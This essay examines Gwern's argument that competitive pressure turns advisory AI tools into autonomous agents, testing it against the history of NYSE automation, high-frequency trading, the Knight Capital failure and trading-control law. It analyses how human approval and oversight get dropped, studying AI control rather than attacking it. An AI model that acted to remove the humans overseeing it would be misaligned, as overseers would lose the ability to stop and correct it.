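# Algorithmic trading as a precedent for competition removing humans from the loop

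## Gwern's argument that competition turns AI tools into agents

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a type of algorithmic trading that depends on very high speed and sends many short-lived orders, though the term has no settled definition. People on stock exchanges used to make these decisions one order at a time. Programs now make a large share of them, and in the fastest trading no person approves an order before it goes out.

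Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have taken an interest in this history as a possible precedent. One way to keep a powerful AI system safe would be to let it only give advice and leave every action to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement will not last, because people who let their systems act will outcompete people who do not. Gwern gives high-frequency trading (HFT) as one example, though trading bears on only some parts of the argument.

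### Tools and agents

The distinction between tools and agents in the essay's title comes from a dispute about how to make advanced AI safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group had neglected this distinction.

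His example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It does not control the car, so a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another or ignore the program.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that begin with the same step, calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its likely intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well, whereas an agent executes A. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they can always choose the version that stops at a summary. He expected even a very general AI to work this way by default.

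That ease of separation also helps anyone who wants an agent. The owner of a good tool has already built the difficult half of one, and only has to replace the summary with an instruction to execute. (The replacement may still take work, for instance where the action needs a robot arm or somebody's legal authority.)

Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to outrace their rivals. He did not dispute the motive, but replied that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also accepted some gradual handover, such as dropping particular review steps in data collection once experience had shown that the process worked as intended.

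Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps over a system:

- With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each action before it happens.
- With a **human on the loop**, a person watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it.
- With the human **out of the loop**, the system acts and nobody is placed to stop it in time.

A Tool AI gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person, so a human is always in the loop. An Agent AI takes actions itself, though its owner may still keep someone on the loop to supervise it. An argument against having a person approve every action is therefore not necessarily an argument against supervision.

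### The essay's two arguments

Gwern gives two reasons why restricting AI systems to being tools will fail. The first is that agents are worth more economically, because they produce results rather than advice and do not have to wait for anyone. The second is that Gwern expects agents to learn and infer better, because an algorithm that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and when to consult an outside source.

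Gwern illustrates this second point with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which is a tool's task. It then played against itself, found positions that no human game contained, and rose from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when not to act should do at least as well as a tool everywhere, and better wherever acting helps. This is because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. Gwern considers the second point more important than the first.

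Algorithmic trading provides almost no evidence for or against Gwern's claim about intelligence. Removing a human trader lets a firm send orders sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make the trading program better at learning. A test of the claim would compare machine-learning systems that choose their own data and computations with systems that do not.

In the economic argument, Gwern supposes that a person overseeing a high-frequency trading (HFT) algorithm accounts for half of the latency, the delay between an event and the system's response. Improving the algorithm could then never make the whole system more than twice as fast, which Gwern calls "a crippling disadvantage". Gwern also treats the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost a large sum to a faulty program in August 2012, as foreseeable. An HFT firm cannot keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, so people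 are slow to find the fault when something breaks.

The other use of the trading example is about what customers want. Gwern argues that they want "a money pump spitting cash at us", not excellent advice about a stock that is worth buying for only a few microseconds. This reason doesn't depend on delay, and it applies to many more activities. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI companies in recent years have tried to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. But customer demand is a weaker reason for removing people, because a customer who wants the result may be content to press "approve" once along the way.

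### The economic argument in four premises

Gwern does not number the steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Once the machine part of a process is good enough, a human approval step costs more than it adds.
2. Under competition, those who drop the step beat those who keep it.
3. This happened in trading.
4. Other uses of AI resemble trading in the ways that matter.

The conclusion is that competition will turn tools into agents.

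The first premise is a claim about costs and benefits, and a little notation helps to show what could make it true or false. Suppose that a reviewer has a probability *p* of catching a bad action, and that such an action would cost the firm an amount *L*. Suppose also that each review costs *w* in wages and *d* in delay, and that the reviewer's own mistakes cost *e* on average. The approval step pays for itself only while

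*pL* > *w* + *d* + *e*.

Better software lowers *p*, because the reviewer has fewer bad actions to catch, and *d* rises when rivals are quick. Gwern also expects *e* to grow, because people who mostly accept a machine's suggestions lose their skill and eventually introduce more errors than they correct. The essay supports this with examples from chess, aviation and military drones. The machine doesn't have to be better than the person at everything, since a firm may accept worse judgement if the machine is much faster or cheaper.

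The premise can fail in two ways, regardless of how capable the machine is. The loss *L* may be so large that even a rare catch justifies the wait, or the delay may cost next to nothing.

The formula also includes only the firm's own losses. A firm that looks only at its own profit has no reason to count the harm a runaway program does to other traders or the market as a whole, so it may drop a check that everyone else would want it to keep. The gap between the firm's loss and the total damage widens as firms let their programs take larger actions, because the damage can exceed what the firm is able to pay.

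The second premise depends on more conditions than the first. A costly human approval step lowers a firm's profit, but it drives the firm out of the market only if rivals can drop the step and the advantage they gain is large enough to decide who gets the business. A law that imposes the same check on every firm removes the disadvantage among the firms it covers. Customers who value the check may also pay for it.

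Whether this happened in trading is a historical question. Confirming it requires evidence that programs won at least partly because the human step was a handicap, not just that they replaced people. Any forecast about AI depends mostly on the fourth premise. Trading could have gone exactly as Gwern describes and still be a poor guide, if delay hurts trading firms in a way that it does not hurt hospitals or law firms.

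### Amdahl's law

Gwern's argument about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When one part of a process gets faster, the time the other parts take still limits how fast the whole process can be.

Let a whole process take time *T*, and let the human step take a share *h* of it. The machine part then takes (1 − *h*)*T*. If engineers make the machine part *s* times faster, the process takes

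*hT* + (1 − *h*)*T*/*s*,

and the speed-up, which is the old time divided by the new time, is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*, the most a firm can gain by speeding up the machine while keeping the person. If the firm instead removes the person and leaves the machine unchanged, the process takes (1 − *h*)*T*, a speed-up of 1/(1 − *h*).

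| Case | Human share *h* | Perfect the machine, keep the person | Remove the person, keep the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the delay is human | 50% | at most 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| A tenth of the delay is human | 10% | at most 10 times as fast | about 1.11 times as fast |
| One-second approval of a one-millisecond decision | about 99.9% | at most 1.001 times as fast | about 1,001 times as fast |
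| One day of approval in a one-year project | about 0.3% | at most 365 times as fast | about 1.003 times as fast |

The essay's 50% case is correct, but its 10% case contains a small error. Gwern writes that if a step takes 10% of the time, eliminating it can raise output by no more than 10%. Eliminating the step cuts the time by 10%, but this raises output by about 11%, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11. The error does not affect the argument.

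The last two rows of the table matter more. One second is quick for a person to read and approve a proposed order, but when the software decides in a millisecond, the approval takes up nearly all of the 1.001-second total. Removing the person cuts the total to 0.001 seconds, while faster software would barely help the firm as long as the person stays. In the one-year project, approval takes one day out of 365, so removing it speeds the work up by only about 0.3%, and few managers would give up a check on a year's work for that gain.

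The human share of the time grows, however, as the machine gets faster. If the machine in the 50% case becomes ten times faster, the process takes 55% of its old time, and the person accounts for 50 of those 55 parts, or about 91%. Removing the person would now make the process eleven times faster, compared with twice as fast before the improvement. This is what Gwern means in saying that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI improves. Similarly, if an AI system did the other 364 days of work in the one-year project in a single day, the approval day would be half of the total.

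But Amdahl's law measures speed, not its value. A thousandfold gain is worth a great deal to a trader if the first order to arrive takes the whole profit, but nothing to someone who will not look at the result until Monday. In the cost formula above, the law helps to work out the length of the delay, but setting the price of the delay, *d*, requires knowledge of the particular business.

The calculation also assumes that the machine stands idle while the person decides. A firm can often avoid this by having staff approve actions in batches, set limits in advance, or watch the program as it runs and intervene if necessary. A person who supervises in this last way, known as being "on the loop", adds no delay to ordinary actions. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against approving very fast actions one by one, but not against keeping a person who can switch the program off.

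### Earlier versions, and how much Gwern concludes

Gwern had made a shorter version of the argument in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum, during the debate that followed Karnofsky's post. Gwern proposed drones as a test. If, within a decade or so, people let drones carry out missions that pilots then flew, a tool AI would offer little protection, because people would turn it into an agent. Gwern already used Amdahl's law there: if the person takes 10% of the time, even an infinitely fast machine can cut the total by no more than 90%. Gwern also cited HFT and Knight Capital as cases in which economic incentives erode safeguards. Karnofsky's post dates from May 2012 and Knight Capital's loss from that August, so this part of the comment was written in August 2012 or later.

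Trading had also come up elsewhere in the debate. One objection was that a program advising a human trader would lose to the fully automated traders already operating in milliseconds. The reply was that human traders still existed, and that if they could make money at all, they would make more with a clever adviser. This led to the claim that only algorithms could compete in high-frequency trading (HFT), while people with tools still dominated trading that was six to twelve orders of magnitude slower. Starting from one millisecond, that means about 17 minutes to about 32 years, which covers most of what ordinary investors do. The participants offered no data for this division, and the further suggestion that the human part was shrinking was explicitly a guess. If the division holds, it is harder to cite trading as a single precedent, since the industry seems to contain both areas where algorithms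 have replaced people and areas where people working with tools still dominate.

Gwern grants that legal regulation, unusual local circumstances, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Gwern expects people to systematically prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

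This claim is easier to defend than the one the title suggests, but harder to test. If a field still keeps people in the loop, the pressure to remove them might be weak, or a law might be holding back strong pressure, and an outside observer can't tell which. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as further reading, disagrees with him about the economics. As Gwern summarises it, the report accepts that agency has benefits but expects AI tools with narrow domains to win in the market.

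## Why machines replaced human traders on stock exchanges

Gwern's second and third premises are that firms which drop the human step beat those that keep it, and that this happened in trading. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is a good historical test of these premises because people there still executed most trades by hand in 2006, years after trading on NASDAQ, the other large US stock market, had become automated.

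### One order, by hand and by machine

Each stock on the NYSE had a specialist, a trader on the exchange floor who ran the auction in that stock. The specialist was also a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Floor brokers brought customers' orders to the specialist and bargained on the customers' behalf.

In 2005, an order to buy 2,000 shares at the best price available reached the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) specialist through a floor broker or through SuperDOT, an electronic delivery system that the exchange had been expanding since 1976. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) explains that the specialist normally had to execute each trade by hand, even if the order arrived electronically. This gave the specialist and the floor brokers a chance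 to take the other side, sometimes at a better price than the one displayed. The NYSE had offered automatic execution at the customer's request since 2000, but only for orders of up to 1,099 shares that named a price limit.

Between October 2006 and January 2007, the NYSE moved nearly all its stocks to a new system called the Hybrid Market, which made automatic execution the default and raised its size limit to one million shares. A computer now matched an investor's buy order with the cheapest offer on its list, went on to the next cheapest if the first seller had too few shares, and reported the trade, all without a person's approval. Specialists could still trade during the day and could now use algorithms to do so. If a stock's price moved too quickly, the system switched that stock back to the manual auction, but just after the launch automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time.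 People still ran the opening and closing auctions.

### What the NYSE's loss of business measures

In a 2010 review of the stock market, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, compared trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change:

| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
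| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE had automated by the end of 2006, so for almost three of the nearly five years that the first row covers, it was competing as one automated exchange among several. A fall in its share during that time can't be the result of computers outcompeting human traders. The row as a whole therefore doesn't measure how people fared against machines.

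The NYSE's loss also looks smaller when measured by volume. Applying its market share in each of the two months to that year's average daily volume gives a fall in its own trading in these stocks from roughly 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion. Nearly all of the growth in trading went to other venues. By September 2009, NASDAQ handled 19.4% of the volume in all US-listed stocks, the NYSE 14.7%, and NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE, 13.2%. Brokers who filled customers' orders themselves, without sending them to an exchange, accounted for another 17.5%. Some of this competition was over fees. Many exchanges paid a rebate to traders whose waiting orders were filled, which attracted high-frequency firms regardless of conditions on the NYSE's floor.

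The floor's share of trading within the NYSE is a better measure of how far machines replaced people, because it excludes business that moved to other exchanges. According to earlier research that Hendershott and Moulton cite, specialists and floor brokers accounted for about 70% of NYSE volume in 1990–91 and 55% by 1997. In Hendershott and Moulton's own data, the share fell to slightly more than 20% by June 2006 and below 10% by mid-2007. Most of the decline therefore came before the Hybrid Market. Customers were already sending more orders electronically and fewer through floor brokers, especially after January 2002, when the NYSE began showing its list of waiting orders to traders off the floor.

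This measure is also limited because it counts only who was trading. Until 2006, the specialist still usually had to execute orders that arrived electronically. Floor traders gradually lost business over at least 15 years, while manual execution remained almost intact and then disappeared within four months.

### Technology, competition and regulation

Technology made it possible to replace human traders, and it also made executing trades by hand harder to sustain. Trading in all NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.9 million trades a day, or about 120 a second over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, to 22.1 million, or about 940 a second. Part of the increase came from traders splitting large orders into many small ones, which works poorly when each piece takes ten seconds to execute. Faster execution therefore encouraged the trading that people were least able to handle. The NYSE expected volume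 to keep rising and gave this as one of its three reasons for the Hybrid Market.

The exchange also automated because customers wanted the option of trading faster instead of waiting for a possibly better price in the auction. Competition between exchanges made this demand hard to ignore. Hendershott and Moulton cite a study by Boehmer, Jennings and Wei, which found that a trading venue receives more orders when its reported execution speed improves. This directly supports the second premise because it shows that venues lost business when they were slow.

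The remaining reason was a change in the law. Trade-through protection bars a trade on one market while another market displays a better price. Before 2005, the protection for NYSE-listed stocks covered manual quotations, which a person had to act on before anyone could trade. If a specialist offered shares at $20.00 and an electronic market offered them at $20.01, a buyer of 2,000 shares might gladly have paid the extra $20 to trade at once. But the electronic market was supposed to match the specialist's price or leave the order to the floor, where the buyer waited about ten seconds and might find that the price was gone. The rule therefore kept faster markets from making full use of their speed.

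The SEC removed this protection in 2005 with a set of rules called Regulation NMS. Under the new trade-through rule, Rule 611, a market has to avoid trading at a worse price than another market's quote only if traders can reach that quote immediately and automatically. The NYSE could have kept its manual auction, but other markets would then have been free to trade at worse prices than it was quoting.

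Trading automated earlier on NASDAQ, which lacked the protection the NYSE had. It had no trading floor, and its stocks had no trade-through rule until Regulation NMS extended one to all listed stocks. The SEC wrote in January 2010 that many venues had traded NASDAQ stocks in a highly automated way for more than a decade, which puts NASDAQ at least six years ahead of the NYSE. The comparison is imperfect because regulators had also intervened in NASDAQ trading. In 1996 the SEC adopted new rules on how dealers must handle customers' orders and took action against NASDAQ market makers for anti-competitive behaviour.

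The NYSE's specialists kept their place for years after machines could have done the job, so competition was clearly not enough by itself to remove them. This does not refute the second premise, which always applied only where rivals could profit by dropping the human step. The old rule took away much of that profit, and manual execution ended when the rule did. It would still be wrong to call this a natural experiment in free competition.

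Regulation NMS removed a protection from manual prices but kept it for automatic ones, so the law, which had favoured floor trading, now favoured machines. Nobody knows how long the specialists would have lasted under a rule that treated both alike.

The SEC may soon treat manual and automated quotes alike by protecting neither. It held a public discussion of trade-through rules in September 2025, and in June 2026 its commissioners voted unanimously to propose scrapping Rule 611, according to *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'* (Gillison, 2026). *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (SEC, 2026) argues that the rule has raised costs, scattered trading over too many exchanges and become unnecessary now that fast links connect the markets. *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) covers objections to the plan,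 which is still only a proposal. An SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Repeal would come too late to test how a manual floor does without special treatment, since the exchanges have all automated.

### Faster trades at wider spreads

The Hybrid Market is also evidence on whether competition selects the better system or just the faster one. The NYSE switched its stocks over in batches, and Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 of them with 500 NASDAQ stocks of similar price and market value. Market-wide events should have affected both sets of stocks, so they could attribute a change in the gap between the two sets to the new system.

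In the published version of the study, Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, report that the time to execute a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one. The spread, which is the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, became wider. This made trading at once more expensive. Prices also became less noisy and therefore more efficient, meaning that they reflected the available information better. (The 2007 draft had reported an increase in short-lived price swings, so the finding on efficiency is less settled than the other two.)

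The spread widened because of adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts a market maker's price knows something the market maker does not. On the floor, the same people dealt with each other every day, so a specialist could punish a broker who exploited private information by treating that broker worse next time. This is not possible in an anonymous electronic system. The specialist's pause delayed trades, but it came with a working relationship that kept some costs down. Floor traders could also abuse their position, because they saw other people's orders before deciding whether to trade.

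The exchange went ahead with automation even though one measure of quality got worse. Competition had rewarded speed, which customers could easily compare between venues, and the new law gave manual prices no trade-through protection. The outcome was not necessarily worse overall, because many traders may have valued a quick and certain trade more than a slightly narrower spread. Automation also looks much better over a longer period than in this one episode. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, write that the move from human to electronic trading has on the whole clearly reduced trading costs, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

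### People against programs in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can, at least in principle, separate a program's speed from its judgement, which is hard to do with market records. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, ran the first laboratory experiment in which people and programs traded in the same market. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and traders earned the difference between their limit and the price they agreed.

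Researchers at IBM ran six trading experiments with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs outperformed the people in all six. On average, people made 87.6% of the profit they would have made if every trade had taken place at the theoretical equilibrium price, and the programs made 102.6%. A trader can exceed 100% by gaining at someone else's expense.

To give people a chance, the IBM team had made the programs pause between actions. The pause was about one second in five of the experiments and about five seconds in the sixth. The programs won even with the longer pause, which suggests that speed was not their only advantage. But *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government by De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011), concluded that the programs' lead in earlier experiments had come mainly from speed, and perhaps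 also from the artificial set-up. In those experiments, everyone had received their orders at the same moment. The reviewers ran new sessions, each with six people and six programs, in which orders arrived gradually over 20 minutes, as they do in a real market. Some of the participants were finance professionals and others were students. In these sessions, the programs were no longer so clearly superior.

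All these experiments were small, and small experiments can mislead. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) reports more than a million simulated sessions, which overturned a ranking of trading programs based on fewer than 30,000. No one has tested people against programs on anything like that scale. The small experiments make it plausible that human delay was a handicap, as the third premise requires, but they cannot show how much of the programs' success it explains.

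### Why a few microseconds are worth paying for

Once programs had replaced people in the fastest trading, the programs began to compete with each other on speed. In the United States, the same stock trades on many exchanges. When its price rises on one, market makers on the others briefly keep offering shares at the old, lower price. They try to cancel those offers, while other firms try to buy the shares before the cancellations arrive. Traders call buying at the old price sniping, or latency arbitrage.

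Exchanges process messages one by one, in order of arrival. Even if several firms see the same news at the same time and understand it equally well, the first to reach the exchange takes the whole profit and the second gets nothing. A lead of a millionth of a second is therefore worth as much as a lead of a full second. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this design for a wasteful contest in which firms keep paying to become slightly faster than each other. They estimated that one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

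Measuring the whole race was harder because ordinary market data leave out the losers. An order that arrives too late doesn't change the exchange's list of orders, so the public record doesn't show it. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the complete message traffic for the 350 largest British companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including the replies telling firms that their orders had failed. They could then identify races by looking for successful and failed orders close together in time.

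A stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs around 200,000 microseconds to react to a signal. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these stocks. Six firms won 82% of the races.

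Market makers recover their losses from sniping by charging a wider spread, so ordinary investors pay for the race. The researchers estimate that ending the race would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, so it is much rougher than the London results.

A firm that waited for human approval would have no chance in these races, which is the strongest support that trading gives to Gwern's argument about delay. But even in the FTSE 100, about 78% of the volume traded outside these races. A firm that only wants to buy shares for a pension fund may have good reasons to automate, but it doesn't usually need to beat other traders by 10 microseconds.

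Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them at a single price that balances supply and demand, instead of handling each order as it arrives. Firms that spotted the same outdated offer would usually land in the same batch, where they would have to outbid each other. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

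The proposal would make tiny differences in speed almost worthless, but it would not bring back the specialists, because a person cannot read and approve an order in a tenth of a second. An auction once a minute would leave enough time, but investors might have to wait up to a minute to trade.

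## What people still control in automated trading

A trading firm that stops approving orders one by one may keep other kinds of control over its program. Someone still decides how much the program may buy, monitors it, changes its code and is legally responsible for it. Gwern's argument about delay applies to these controls only if they slow the program down.

| Kind of control | Who has it in the fastest trading |
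|---|---|
| Approving each order | Programs |
| Setting limits | People choose the limits and programs enforce them |
| Watching the program and stopping it | People and programs share this |
| Designing and changing the program | People, with some help from machine learning |
| Answering for it in law | Firms and their managers |

Trading firms let machines approve orders because waiting for a person delayed every one. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and former trader, recalls preparing several possible trades before US employment figures came out and then rushing to send the right one. Hall adds that no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

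A risk manager sets a limit in advance, for example that a program may hold no more than $5 million of shares, and a computer checks each order against it. The check still takes a little time, so a firm in the London races could gain by skipping it unless the law requires every firm to run it.

A person watching the program has to notice a fault, understand it and act while the program keeps trading. Changes to the code take days or weeks, so a firm loses almost no trades by adding an hour of review. As Hall understood it in 2024, firms used deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, to look for trading signals, but built those signals into simpler and more predictable algorithms.

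### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital, Gwern's example, was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The system that failed, SMARS, was an order router. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges and other venues. It did not decide which shares were worth buying.

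The fault went back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could use an NYSE program for retail orders due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. Staff copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

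On 1 August, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions, about 19,000 per order and 1,500 a second.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or more than $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

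### What Knight's staff could see and do

Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, and Knight's staff were too slow to help, as Gwern would expect. But the SEC's findings show that Knight did have people supervising its trading, and that they were poorly equipped and had no clear instructions.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

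After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position growing in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so it relied entirely on someone watching it. That person also had to remember the limits, because the tool did not display them. In heavy trading, the tool fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

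The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm also had no overall limit that could stop orders automatically. Staff had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

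This supports Gwern's view that people cannot reliably rescue a fast system once it goes wrong. The cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, *e* in the earlier formula, was high that morning.

Knight's $460 million loss is not evidence that competition made safeguards unaffordable, because the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event. Knight could have done this check in the days before 1 August without delaying any orders. If the check had cost $1,000 in wages, it would have been worth doing even with a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing the loss. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code. By the time of the SEC's order, one of Knight's trading groups also had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much.

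The SEC was looking for breaches of its rules, so its findings don't establish why Knight lacked these safeguards. Knight may have been in a hurry, since the SEC had approved the NYSE's retail program only four weeks before the program began. Complacency is at least as plausible an explanation. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and the firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

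### What the law requires

Knight was already legally required to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have pre-trade limits, automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market.

These checks must stop orders that would put a customer or the broker over a set credit or capital limit. They must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a paper on controls for AI trading agents, notes that the broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control".

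The rule also makes a named person answerable. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The certificate covered only Knight's "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what the failure had cost it, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

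*Type-Checked Compliance* proposes to let an AI agent's order through only if a computer can prove that the order is within the limits. The paper argues that a filter that blocks 99.9% of bad orders would not satisfy the rule. That reading seems too strict, because the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, and "exclusive control" refers to who runs the checks. Speed is a better argument for exact checks. At 1,500 bad orders a second, a filter that missed 0.1% would let through more than one every second.

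The European Union (EU) regulates algorithmic trading through a law, MiFID II, and a detailed technical standard, RTS 6. Firms must monitor their algorithms in real time and be able to stop them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, lists among the requirements of the US and EU regimes pre-trade limits, kill switches that let a firm halt a program's trading at once, surveillance for market manipulation, and thorough records.

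Hall thinks neural networks that trade would need internal limits and human oversight with a kill switch, because nobody can make them fully predictable. In Hall's view "the buck stops with the manager", who cannot excuse a loss by saying the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it.

Firms do not always comply well with these rules. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), checked how well ten firms that trade with their own money complied with the British version of RTS 6. Most understood their obligations, but *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, lists weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA sought formal assurances from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on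 algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

Knight's failures 13 years earlier were also in testing and deployment. Both happen before a program starts trading, so competition over microseconds doesn't explain well why firms neglect them.

### The NYSE floor in the Flash Crash

The NYSE kept some manual trading after it automated. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) examines how the exchange did this, drawing on interviews and visits to the trading floor. In November 2008, the exchange turned its specialists into "designated market makers", who trade by algorithm during the day but run manual auctions at the open and close, in special situations and in crises.

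Beunza and Millo call this "blended automation" and compare it to flying, where the pilot takes over from the autopilot for take-off, landing and turbulence. The daily auctions also keep people in practice for emergencies. A sharp price move automatically pauses electronic trading in a stock, as in the Hybrid Market.

Beunza and Millo's main evidence that the design works is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. In the official account, which they summarise, a fund had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and traded heavily. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Those firms then reached their risk limits and withdrew. With few buyers left,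 shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

Beunza and Millo report that after the 2010 Flash Crash, rival exchanges without trading floors cancelled more than 15,000 trades as clearly erroneous, while the NYSE cancelled none. They credit the people on the NYSE's floor. Floor brokers ran to the market makers' posts to confer, and people there could see that no economic news justified the fall. Procter & Gamble's shares fell as low as $56 on the NYSE and $39 elsewhere.

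The figure of 15,000 comes from a letter by the NYSE's lawyer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released preliminary findings on 18 May 2010. The official figures also show no cancelled trades on the NYSE, but 20,761 elsewhere. Of these, 4,903 were on NYSE Arca, the NYSE's electronic sister exchange. Leaving them out gives 15,858, which may explain the lawyer's figure. The NYSE also kept trading, with about 1.04 million trades in the 20 minutes from 2:40 p.m., up from 0.67 million in the previous 20.

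Even so, the comparison makes the NYSE floor look better than it should. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE. Most of them were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Exchanges also cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, so a sale at half that price would have stood.

Another exchange, BATS, also had no floor but still did fairly well. It had about 16% of the trades in those 20 minutes but only 5% of the cancelled trades. This may have been because of how it handled stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, such as one cent, at which market makers do not expect to trade.

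The automatic pause itself was probably responsible for much of the effect on the NYSE too. Beunza and Millo report that it normally started about 50 times a day, but more than 70,000 times on the day of the crash. That is over 20 pauses per NYSE-listed stock, far too many for people to have considered each one carefully.

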